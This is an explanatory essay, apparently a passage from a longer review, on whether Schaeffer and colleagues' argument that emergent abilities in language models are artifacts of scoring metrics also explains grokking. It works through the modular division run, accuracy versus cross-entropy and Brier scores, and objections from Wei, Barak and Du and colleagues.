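# Does the metric-artifact critique of emergent abilities also explain away grokking?

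## Emergent abilities, grokking and the metrics that score them

Emergent abilities and grokking are two patterns of sudden improvement in neural networks. An emergent ability is a skill, such as adding three-digit numbers, that larger language models have but small ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted from the small models' results. Grokking happens during the training of a single network. The network soon gets nearly all its training questions right, but it starts getting new questions of the same kind right only much later. Researchers usually plot both patterns as a flat line that turns steeply upward.

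In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many emergent abilities appear suddenly because the scoring rules give no credit for nearly right answers. Most graphs of grokking use the same kind of scoring rule, so the objection might apply there too. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), Jeffares and van der Schaar relay a remark that grokking often looks striking because of the choice of metric, and they note the similarity to the dispute over emergent abilities. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) draws the same parallel. Whether the objection also explains away grokking depends on what the scoring rules measure and on which of several claims people mean when they say that a network has grokked.

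### Training, testing and scale

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers in small steps. At each step, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on some examples.

Researchers train a network on part of their examples, the training data, and hold back the rest as test data (many papers say "validation data"). A network generalizes if it scores high on the test data. A high score on the training data is weak evidence of this, because a network with enough weights can fit that data by storing every answer separately.

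### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) give the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. It follows, they add, that extrapolating the trend of the smaller models could not have predicted it. When performance is plotted against scale, the score stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance. They measure scale by the number of parameters or by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

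*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* includes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jump at about 2 × 10^22 operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models do so at about 10^23 operations (68 billion parameters). Another test, Word in Context, shows how badly extrapolation can fail. Given a single worked example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without any major change of architecture.

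However, the scale at which an ability emerges can differ between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM (62 billion parameters) performs above chance while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) do not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

Schaeffer and colleagues reduce the definition of emergent abilities to sharpness and unpredictability. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, favor a proposal that an ability counts as emergent only if a new, simpler description of the network's internals explains it. On that view, an abrupt performance curve is neither necessary nor sufficient. The dispute about metrics is about the shape of these curves, so it concerns Wei and colleagues' definition rather than this one.

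### The division run

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the second phenomenon in *Grokking*. Their best-known run uses division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96, as a clock starts again after 12. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 20 times 5 is 100, which is 97 plus 3. There are 9,312 possible divisions, because x can be any number from 0 to 96 and y can be any of these except 0. Power and colleagues trained on a random half of them and tested on the other half.

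The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 20 is next to 21. It therefore has to learn any structure from the equations, and Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols.

Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 10^3 steps. Test accuracy showed very little sign of generalization until 10^5 steps and approached the training level only near 10^6 steps.

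This is an extreme case, and Power and colleagues chose it as one. In most of their other runs they used weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the network's weights, so that only weights which keep lowering the loss stay large. In their comparison of training methods it more than halved the amount of data the network needed, measured against most of the alternatives. For the division run they switched it off and allowed 10^6 steps instead of the usual 10^5, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. (That weight decay is dispensable has mathematical support as well: Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that grokking occurs without it in a simple model.)

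The delay also depends on the amount of data. Long delays were typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize in the time allowed. With more data, the training and test accuracy curves ran closer together. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table, and removing a further 1 percent lengthened the median time to 99 percent test accuracy by 40 to 50 percent.

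### What the metrics measure

For every question the network outputs a probability for each possible answer. A metric turns those probabilities into a score.

Accuracy scores the model's most probable answer to each question as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then averages the scores. Exact match extends this rule to answers of several tokens, scoring 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. A token is the unit of text that a language model produces at each step, such as a digit or a piece of a word. In the division task the answer is a single token, so exact match and accuracy coincide, and small errors cannot accumulate across digits as they can in a long sum. The score for each question still jumps from 0 to 1 when the correct answer becomes the most probable one.

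Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the questions. A probability of 1 scores 0, and a probability of one half scores 0.69. Training minimizes cross-entropy in language models and in networks like the one in the division run, so "test loss" in this literature usually means cross-entropy on the test data. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer. Lower is better for both cross-entropy and the Brier score.

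Suppose that the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.01 and a wrong one stays at 0.35. During training, the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.34. Cross-entropy falls from 4.61 to 1.08, but accuracy on that question stays at 0. When the probability rises further to 0.36, accuracy jumps to 1, while cross-entropy falls only slightly, to 1.02.

Each of the 97 possible answers to the division task appears 96 times in the table, so chance accuracy is 1 in 97. The chance-level cross-entropy, for a network that assigns equal probability to all 97 answers, is ln 97, or about 4.57.

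| Metric | Perfect | Chance, division mod 97 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (here the same as exact match) | 100% | about 1% | 0% |
| Cross-entropy | 0 | about 4.57 | no limit |
| Brier score | 0 | about 0.99 | 2 |

Chance accuracy is only one percentage point above zero, so a network has almost no room to score below it. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it can show performance far worse than chance. A network that gives the right answer a probability of one in a million scores 13.8 on that question, three times the chance value. An accuracy of 1 percent can therefore come from a network that spreads probability evenly or from one that assigns near-certainty to wrong answers, and cross-entropy distinguishes the two.

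Even test accuracy is only roughly flat at chance before grokking. When Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) repeated the division run in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, test accuracy rose slightly above chance early on because the network learned that 0 divided by anything is 0. Accuracy on the remaining questions then fell below chance as the network fitted its training data. Power and colleagues' original curve shows the same small bump.

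### Two differences between the phenomena

Some researchers think emergence and grokking are related. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), for instance, traces both to competition inside the network between parts that memorize and parts that generalize. But graphs of emergence and graphs of grokking show different things, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

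Each point on a graph of an emergent ability is a separately trained model, and there are few points. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's API offered four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, with no measurements in between, so a steep line across that gap may hide a gradual rise. Researchers study grokking in one model as it trains, and can score it at as many steps as time and disk space allow.

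Nearly all the evidence about grokking comes from single training runs, but grokking can appear across model sizes, where people look for emergence. Davies and colleagues also trained transformers of many widths on modular division, for 400,000 steps each, and compared the finished models by size. As size increased, test loss fell, rose steeply around the size at which the models began to fit their training data, and fell again for the largest models. They call this model-wise grokking.

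Emergence also concerns one curve, whereas grokking concerns the gap between two. If training accuracy in the division run had stayed low and then risen together with test accuracy after 10^5 steps, the test curve would look the same, but nobody would call it grokking; the network would just have been slow to learn. An explanation of grokking based on the metric must therefore also explain why two curves scored by the same rule rise at very different times. It may still succeed, for instance if the network improves steadily on the test questions throughout training but takes longer to reach the cut-off on them.

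### Delay, abruptness and reversal

Jeffares and van der Schaar note that the definition of grokking "is not strict". Researchers tend to call a run more grokking-like when the delay between training and test improvement is longer, when training performance is nearly perfect, and when test performance jumps more abruptly, at least under a metric such as accuracy. Others define grokking by loss. *Grokking Explained* (Carvalho, Garcez and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a sharp drop in test loss that comes only after training loss has converged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internals of networks, likewise describes it as low training loss followed much later by generalization. Grokking in accuracy is a late rise in test accuracy, while grokking in loss is a late fall in test loss, after it has stayed flat or risen while training loss fell. A run might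 show only one of the two.

The claim can be split into three parts. The *delay* is the number of training steps between success on the training data and success on the test data. *Abruptness* is how short the rise in test performance is compared with the time before it. A *reversal* is a rise in test loss followed by a fall that undoes it, as in Power and colleagues' loss curve for the division run.

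None of these implies the others. Test accuracy could begin to improve late and then rise very slowly, which would be a delay without abruptness. It could also jump at the same time as training accuracy, with no delay. Test loss could stay level for 10^5 steps and then drop, which would be a delay without a reversal. Showing that the jump is an effect of scoring would therefore explain the abruptness, but the delay would still need a separate argument.

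### Three tests

For each of these parts one can ask whether it is still there after a change in the way of measuring.

The simplest change is to rescore the same network's outputs with a continuous metric, such as cross-entropy or the Brier score. If a feature of the results then disappears, it is a metric artifact, meaning it came from the scoring rule and not from a change in the model.

Another is to rescale or replace an axis. Power and colleagues plotted the division run against a logarithmic axis, which gives every tenfold increase in steps the same width. Test accuracy climbs between 10^5 and 10^6 steps, so the climb takes up one sixth of the graph. On a linear axis it would take up nine tenths. Most of the climb may happen in a shorter stretch, but the round figures do not settle that. Rescaling the time axis can make a delay look longer or shorter, but it cannot remove the delay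 because the order of events stays the same. Berti and colleagues object that Schaeffer and colleagues, in one of their figures, switched the vertical axis for accuracy to a logarithmic scale, where a leap from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent can look like a smooth climb. Replacing an axis is a larger change than rescaling it. Wei and colleagues plotted scores on a broad knowledge test against the models' loss-like score on ordinary text instead of against compute. The curves had much the same shape, since compute and the loss-like score happened to move together in the models they used.

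The third test moves the threshold, the cut-off that turns a continuous quantity into "right" or into "has generalized". Gning and Dohmatob make its role explicit. For any quantity S that changes during training and any level δ, they define a hitting time

T_δ(S) = the first time t at which S(t) ≥ δ.

A delay is then the difference between two hitting times, each of which depends on a chosen accuracy threshold. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay in passes through the training data, from when training accuracy first reaches 99 percent to when test accuracy first reaches 98 percent. It repeats this for ten random starting points per model size and counts a size as consistently grokking only if all ten delays are positive. Lowering the test threshold to 50 percent would shorten the delays or leave them unchanged, and some might vanish. A hitting time can also be infinite.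 In Gning and Dohmatob's model, excessive weight decay keeps test accuracy permanently below the chosen threshold, even where the network has partly learned the feature that determines the answer.

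## Re-scoring language-model outputs: the case that emergence comes from the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether emergent abilities come from the scoring rule by re-scoring existing language-model answers with a different metric. Other researchers had already suspected the metric. Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact match on long answers can make many small improvements look like one sudden one. The team behind BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, had also noticed that accuracy could jump where cross-entropy did not. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed this suspicion as a formula and derived predictions from it.

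### From loss to exact match

The formula describes a family of models that differ only in their number of parameters, N. It assumes that the cross-entropy per token falls as a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

The constant c is the size at which the loss equals 1, and α sets how fast the loss falls. If α is −0.5, a model with four times as many parameters has half the loss. The power law is only an illustration, and the argument works for any smooth, predictable decline. Schaeffer and colleagues expect such a decline because of neural scaling laws, the repeated finding that test loss falls as a power law in model size, training data or compute.

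Undoing the logarithm in the cross-entropy gives the probability of getting one token right:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N)) = exp(−(N/c)^α).

Now suppose that the correct answer has L tokens and that an error on one token does not make an error on another more likely. Then

exact match = p^L,

expected number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p).

The number of wrong tokens is close to the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. The derivation assumes that all tokens are equally hard and that their errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true of real models, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

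The table below compares the two metrics for a five-token answer. The model-size column assumes that α is −0.5 and sets the first model's size to 1.

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Model size | Exact match | Wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3.8 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 43 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 183 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The model makes one fewer mistake per answer when p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and again when p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but exact match gains 14 percentage points in the first step and 42 in the second.

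Substituting p(N) into p^L gives exp(−L(N/c)^α). Multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as dividing N by L^(1/|α|), so on a logarithmic size axis, the five-token curve is the one-token curve moved to the right, with its shape unchanged. With α at −0.5, it moves by a factor of 25. Longer answers make exact match rise more steeply with p, but on the logarithmic size axis they move the rise to larger models without making it steeper. If most of the models in a family are too small to have reached the rise, the ability looks absent and then appears in the largest one. Edit distance follows the one-token curve, so it starts to improve in models 25 times smaller.

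Multiple-choice questions need a different argument because the model picks one option, so there are no token probabilities to multiply. BIG-Bench's multiple-choice grade is accuracy restricted to the listed options, so a steady rise in the correct option's probability produces a sudden jump in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues replace this grade with the continuous Brier score.

### GPT-3 arithmetic and the number of test questions

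Schaeffer and colleagues tested the formula on four sizes of GPT-3 and two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily from the smallest model to the largest. As the formula predicts, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to it.

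Four models are too few to establish either a jump or a smooth curve, so the agreement with the formula on answer length is the more informative result.

They also predicted that the small models' true accuracy was above zero, since a test of n questions cannot measure an accuracy between 0 and 1/n. If answers are five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability 0.2, its true exact-match rate is 0.2^5, or 0.00032, and it has a 97 percent chance of getting none right in a test of 100 questions. A better model, with a probability of 0.3 per token, has a true rate of 0.00243, nearly eight times as high, but still has a 78 percent chance of scoring zero. The improvement would be visible with 10,000 questions, where the two models would get about 3 and 24 right.

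Schaeffer and colleagues generated additional arithmetic problems and found that all four GPT-3 models scored above chance, with accuracy rising steadily with model size. Berti and colleagues object to the logarithmic accuracy axis in the plot of these results, but the finding that the small models sometimes succeed does not depend on the axis.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the idea much further in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They randomly sampled each model's answers to the same question repeatedly instead of writing more questions, stopping when one or two answers passed or the model had made 100,000 attempts. They estimated the success rate by dividing passes by attempts. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The small models' success rates were on the order of 1 in 100,000 and rose steadily with size.

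Such fine measurements allow a stricter test of the formula. If the success rate is exp(−L(N/c)^α), then log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log N is a straight line. Hu and colleagues found nearly straight lines on three tasks and used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, their best prediction was 0.05987 and the measured rate was 0.05990. The same method did worse on Emoji Movie, a task that researchers often cite as emergent, where it predicted 0.0031 against a measured 0.0026, an error of 19 percent. The predicted model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one they had fitted.

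The formula failed on another set of eight tasks, which test whether a model can pick up deliberately odd patterns from its prompt. Success on five of them accelerated with size, and the other three were too hard for the smallest models to give usable estimates. Hu and colleagues prove that requiring several correct steps cannot explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula at its own rate, success on the whole task slows down relative to the straight line, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that the best one takes over. They borrow this idea from a theory of grokking, though they call their validation of it superficial. Each task had only 20 questions. Even so, finer measurement replaced the jump on these tasks with a smooth curve, but the formula did not predict that curve.

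### BIG-Bench and LaMDA

The other model families with claimed emergent abilities were closed to outside queries at the time, so for these Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published results. They reasoned that if an ability really belongs to a model and a task, it should appear under every reasonable metric. To search BIG-Bench automatically they used an existing emergence score:

emergence score = ±(highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighboring sizes).

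The emergence score is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. The score is crude when there are few models. Four models scoring 10, 16, 24 and 90 percent get an emergence score of 10, the same as eleven models whose results rise in ten equal steps.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had annotated by hand. These abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of those, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92 percent of the abilities. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use these two metrics, because if most tasks use them, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause.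 The stronger evidence is that the jumps rarely appeared under other metrics, even though BIG-Bench often scores one task with several.

Wei and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. On three tasks with free-form answers, performance jumped under every metric that BIG-Bench provides, including three that give partial credit (BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT). Schaeffer and colleagues show, however, that partial credit does not make a metric linear. BLEU measures how many sequences of one, two, three and four words an answer shares with the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four match rates. If any rate is zero, the whole score is zero, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequences. In their simulations, raising the error rate per token from 0.05 to 0.1 made both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fall sharply. They do not analyze BLEURT this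 way, so they resolve the contradiction only partly.

They also point out that searching enough combinations of task, metric and model family will turn up some jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations, although they put the total at about a million.

BIG-Bench published enough of the LaMDA models' outputs to allow re-scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues chose tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.

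Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, dispute what this result means. They compare two imaginary models that ignore the question and always give the same probabilities to four options, each of which is correct equally often. One gives the first option a probability of 1 and has an average Brier score of 1.5. The other gives every option 0.25 and scores 0.75, which is twice as good because lower is better, but neither model knows anything about the questions. A model's score may therefore fall as far as 0.75, the score for uniform guessing, simply because its probabilities become less extreme.

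The four LaMDA tasks have 2, 2, 4 and 5 options. Du and colleagues infer that the published Brier scores are divided by the number of options, in which case uniform guessing scores 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model scores better than this. If the inference is right, the smooth curves mostly show models doing no better than guessing, and the ability to pick the correct answer still appears only at the largest size.

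Wei and colleagues' data on LaMDA fit this reading. On three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options both changed as the models grew, because larger models gave fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1. At a certain scale the two curves separated, and accuracy rose substantially. The improvement at smaller sizes was real, but part of it was in something other than telling right answers from wrong ones.

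Some of the critique's original proponents have since found a related limit. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between score and training compute across each family's models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. When they divided the correct option's probability by the total probability of all the available options, only 40 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Using the Brier score instead made little difference, and using accuracy lowered the correlations further.

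Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. If a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4, it is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly and wrong if one wrong option gets all of it. The probabilities of the wrong options can move erratically with scale, so accuracy is not a distorted version of one smoothly improving quantity, and a continuous metric that includes those probabilities will not make the results predictable.

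### Emergence on demand in vision networks

If a metric can produce emergence, researchers should be able to create emergence where nobody has reported it. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with three kinds of image network.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard collection of photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of test images with an error below a cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.003 or 0.004, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear quite suddenly in the larger networks.

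The other two demonstrations required several correct answers at once. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size when each image was scored separately, but seemed to jump when they had to get three in a row right. An older type of network that reads handwritten digits did the same when it had to get all of 6, 8 or 10 digits right.

These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that any particular jump in a language model arose this way. The argument therefore depends more on the re-scored GPT-3 and LaMDA outputs.

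### How much Schaeffer and colleagues claim

The paper's title is stronger than its conclusions. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, and they caution readers not to conclude that large language models cannot have such abilities. They could not query several of the models reported to have emergent abilities, including PaLM. They also accept that some abilities may really appear abruptly, for example because a scaling law changes slope at a certain model size.

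No one in the debate denies that large models can do things that small ones cannot. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* quotes Koyejo, the senior author, as saying that strong claims of emergence depend as much on the choice of measurement as on the models. He disputes that the change is sudden and unpredictable.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not extend the critique to grokking. They mention grokking only in an appendix, where they list ways it differs from emergence. One difference is that researchers study grokking mostly in small networks on toy algorithmic tasks, and emergence mostly in large models on language benchmarks.

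### Barak's hurdle

Boaz Barak accepts the calculation but not the word "mirage". Barak (2023), in the essay *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete who is learning to jump over a one-meter hurdle. With training, the height that the athlete can jump increases continuously. The probability of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. (Barak had seen a similar contrast inside networks, where weights changed gradually while the test score jumped.)

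He nevertheless denies that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks are like the hurdle. A long chain of reasoning requires every step to be right. With 20 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the chain 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. For someone who needs the finished result, going from 12 to 82 percent is a real change in what the model can do, even if the success rate per step improved smoothly.

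Barak also argues that the formula is useful for forecasting only if one can split a task into steps and measure each of them, and for many tasks nobody knows how to do this before solving them. One might predict a planned model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot. Repeated sampling partly avoids this problem because it measures success on the whole task. But it works only if the small models succeed at least occasionally, and Hu and colleagues' smallest models failed to solve the hardest tasks even after 100,000 attempts.

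### Wei's objections

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei objects to partial credit more bluntly. The correct answer to 15 + 23 is 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei argues that giving it some credit does not help test whether the model can add, and that any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

Edit distance illustrates the arbitrariness. If the correct sum is 378 and each digit is one token, the answer 978 has one wrong digit and is 600 too high, while 380 has two wrong digits and is only 2 too high. Edit distance rates 978 as the better answer. However, the objection misses part of the critique, because Schaeffer and colleagues need edit distance only to show that the models' outputs were changing before the change appeared in exact-match scores. It can show that without being a good measure of arithmetic skill.

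Wei's more important objection is that a smooth substitute metric matters only if it lets researchers predict scores on the abrupt one, and he had seen no substantial evidence that it does. The computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly told Quanta Magazine that the critique does not show when, or under which metric, an abrupt improvement will appear, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

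Later work has narrowed this gap but not closed it. Besides Hu and colleagues' forecasts, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses smaller models given extra training on a task to predict the point of emergence. The predictions worked for models with up to 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and up to 3.9 times as much on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only about twice as much on two other benchmarks. By Wei's account, OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, so abrupt abilities remain much harder to forecast than loss.

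Wei also denies that re-scoring always removes the jump. When he and his colleagues plotted cross-entropy for six emergent tasks, it improved at sizes where the usual metrics were still near chance, as the critique predicts. But on the three tasks with free-form answers, the cross-entropy curve bent at about the size where the usual score began to rise sharply. On one of them, transcribing English into phonetic symbols, Wei sees a large kink that would have been hard to predict. Exact match could not have caused the kink, because it isn't used to calculate cross-entropy. This is some evidence that certain language-model transitions persist under continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues the same from the largest loss on any single token.

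Wei grants that testing more model sizes might fill in the jump, but argues that performance would still be flat up to some size and rise beyond it, so nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. This is right about exact match at ordinary test sizes. With enough samples, though, the flat part often is not flat, and Hu and colleagues extrapolate from that region. Wei also replotted an arithmetic curve with a linear axis for model size, and the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained.

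His last objection needs no new measurements. On some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises steeply. The formula cannot produce such a curve, because if p rises steadily with size, so does p^L, and so does any other score that increases whenever p does. Such a score can delay or compress an improvement, but it cannot turn it into a decline. Multiple-choice accuracy is a partial exception, because it can fall while the probability of the correct option rises if the probability of one wrong option rises faster, though even then something in the model has changed for the worse.

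### The premises

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the threshold version of the critique in general form. Let Z(s) be a continuous score at scale s and τ the threshold for success. The reported ability is then

A(s) = P(Z(s) > τ),

which can jump even if the distribution of Z(s) changes smoothly. One can read the probability as the share of test questions on which the model succeeds. How abruptly A rises then depends on how much the questions differ. Suppose that Z follows a normal distribution across questions, with mean a log s + b and standard deviation σ. A climbs from 10 to 90 percent while log s increases by 2.56σ/a. If all the questions are equally hard, σ is zero and A is a vertical step. If their difficulty varies widely, each question still flips from wrong to right at one point, but the average rises gradually.

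To explain an abrupt curve as a metric artifact, one therefore needs the following premises.

1. Some underlying quantity improves smoothly along the horizontal axis of the graph. For emergent abilities this is usually the loss per token, and scaling laws make the premise plausible, although loss on a particular task can still have a kink. For grokking, the quantity would have to improve on the test questions as training goes on. Scaling laws offer little support for that, since they mostly compare separately trained models.

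2. The scoring rule turns this smooth improvement into an abrupt one, either by multiplying many probabilities or by applying a threshold. If it applies a threshold to each question, many questions must also cross at about the same point. In the division task, with its single-token answers, only the threshold could do the work.

3. In some cases, there are too few test questions to detect small successes, or too few models to show the curve between the low scores and the high ones. Neither shortage need affect the division run, where 4,656 test questions can register an accuracy as low as about 0.02 percent.

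## Language-model transitions that remain under continuous metrics

Several studies have found late or sudden improvements in language models that remain under continuous metrics. If none remained, grokking would look like another metric artifact. However, not all of the remaining improvements are abrupt, and some are abrupt along an axis that has no counterpart in a grokking run.

### A turning point at a loss of 2.2

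Du and colleagues, who disputed the re-scoring of LaMDA, trained three models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The researchers tested each model about every 43 billion tokens, up to 3 trillion tokens (2.5 trillion for the largest), which gave roughly 70 measurements for each of the smaller models and 58 for the largest. These measurements are close enough together to show a gradual rise, which the wide gaps between the four sizes of GPT-3 could have hidden.

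"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" plots scores on twelve benchmarks against pre-training loss, the average cross-entropy on the text that the model learns from. On eight benchmarks, the models improved from the start. On the other four, they did no better than guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, after which their scores began to rise. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a collection of exam questions in Chinese), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

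Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The turning point appeared under both.

The probability of the correct option is better evidence than the Brier score, which a model can improve just by making its probabilities less extreme, as in the dispute over LaMDA. Doing so cannot raise the average probability of the correct option. In both benchmarks each of the four options is correct equally often, so a model that ignores the question assigns the correct one a probability of 0.25 on average, however it divides its probability among them.

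The Brier score is harder to interpret because it was already falling before the turning point. Du and colleagues discount that early fall because the score was still no better than 0.75, the value for uniform guessing. But a model can score worse than 0.75 and still answer more accurately than guessing would. For example, a model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40 percent of the time scores 1.2. The Brier score alone would therefore be weak evidence for a turning point.

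Tracking only the correct option's probability over the whole vocabulary can also mislead, because it ignores the wrong options. Xia and colleagues (2023) did roughly this on BIG-Bench and found smooth improvement on almost every task. Du and colleagues reply that in the same data the wrong options were also becoming more probable, and that the probabilities of correct and wrong options separated only at the end of training. In their 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues also attributed the poor predictability of multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. That is not evidence of jumps, because a question's score can correlate poorly with compute just because it fluctuates.

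The original critique may still apply to GSM8K. Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, after several steps of written reasoning, so the late rise in scores could come from multiplying per-token probabilities.

### Loss as the horizontal axis

When Du and colleagues plotted performance against pre-training loss, the three models, which differ in size, had nearly the same score at a given loss on most tasks. Their curves stayed apart when plotted against compute. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss.

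Plotting against loss instead of tokens cannot have created the turning point. Loss falls fairly steadily during training, so the checkpoints stay in almost the same order. A flat stretch stays flat and ends at the same checkpoint.

The steepness after that point is another matter. Suppose, for illustration, that loss depends on model size N as

loss(N) = 1.6 + (N₀/N)^0.08,

where N₀ is a constant. Getting from 2.2 to 2.1 then takes a model about 10 times as large, and getting from 2.1 to 2.0 takes a further factor of 16. A score that shoots up against loss could rise slowly against size, even on a logarithmic axis.

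Scores improve gradually even when plotted against loss. Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" below a loss of 2.2, although Berti and colleagues describe the improvement as abrupt. In Du and colleagues' definition, performance above chance is zero until the loss reaches a threshold, then increases as the loss falls further. If that increase starts from zero, the curve has a corner but no jump. The correlation between MMLU accuracy and loss is −0.90, so a straight line through all the checkpoints, including the flat part, accounts for about 80 percent of the variation. On the eight benchmarks without a turning point, the correlations range from −0.96 to −0.99.

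A long flat stretch remains here after the change of metric, and it gives no warning of the climb. This supports Wei's complaint about prediction more than it supports any claim about suddenness. During that stretch, accuracy could have missed improvements smaller than the noise from guessing, which depends on the size of the test. A model that guesses will typically score within about 0.4 percentage points of 25 percent on MMLU, which has 14,042 test questions, and within about 1.2 points on C-Eval, which has 1,346.

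The turning point at a loss of 2.2 is specific to one corpus and one tokenizer, and Du and colleagues warn that losses from different corpora are not comparable. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on up to 500 billion tokens, but all of these stayed close to chance on the four tasks, so they confirm only that performance is flat before the turning point. Results from two public model families, LLaMA and Pythia, fit the general link between loss and performance but cannot test the turning point, because the largest Pythia model never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K and LLaMA's developers released no intermediate checkpoints. Loss also does not always determine ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had the same perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, but performed very differently on downstream tasks.

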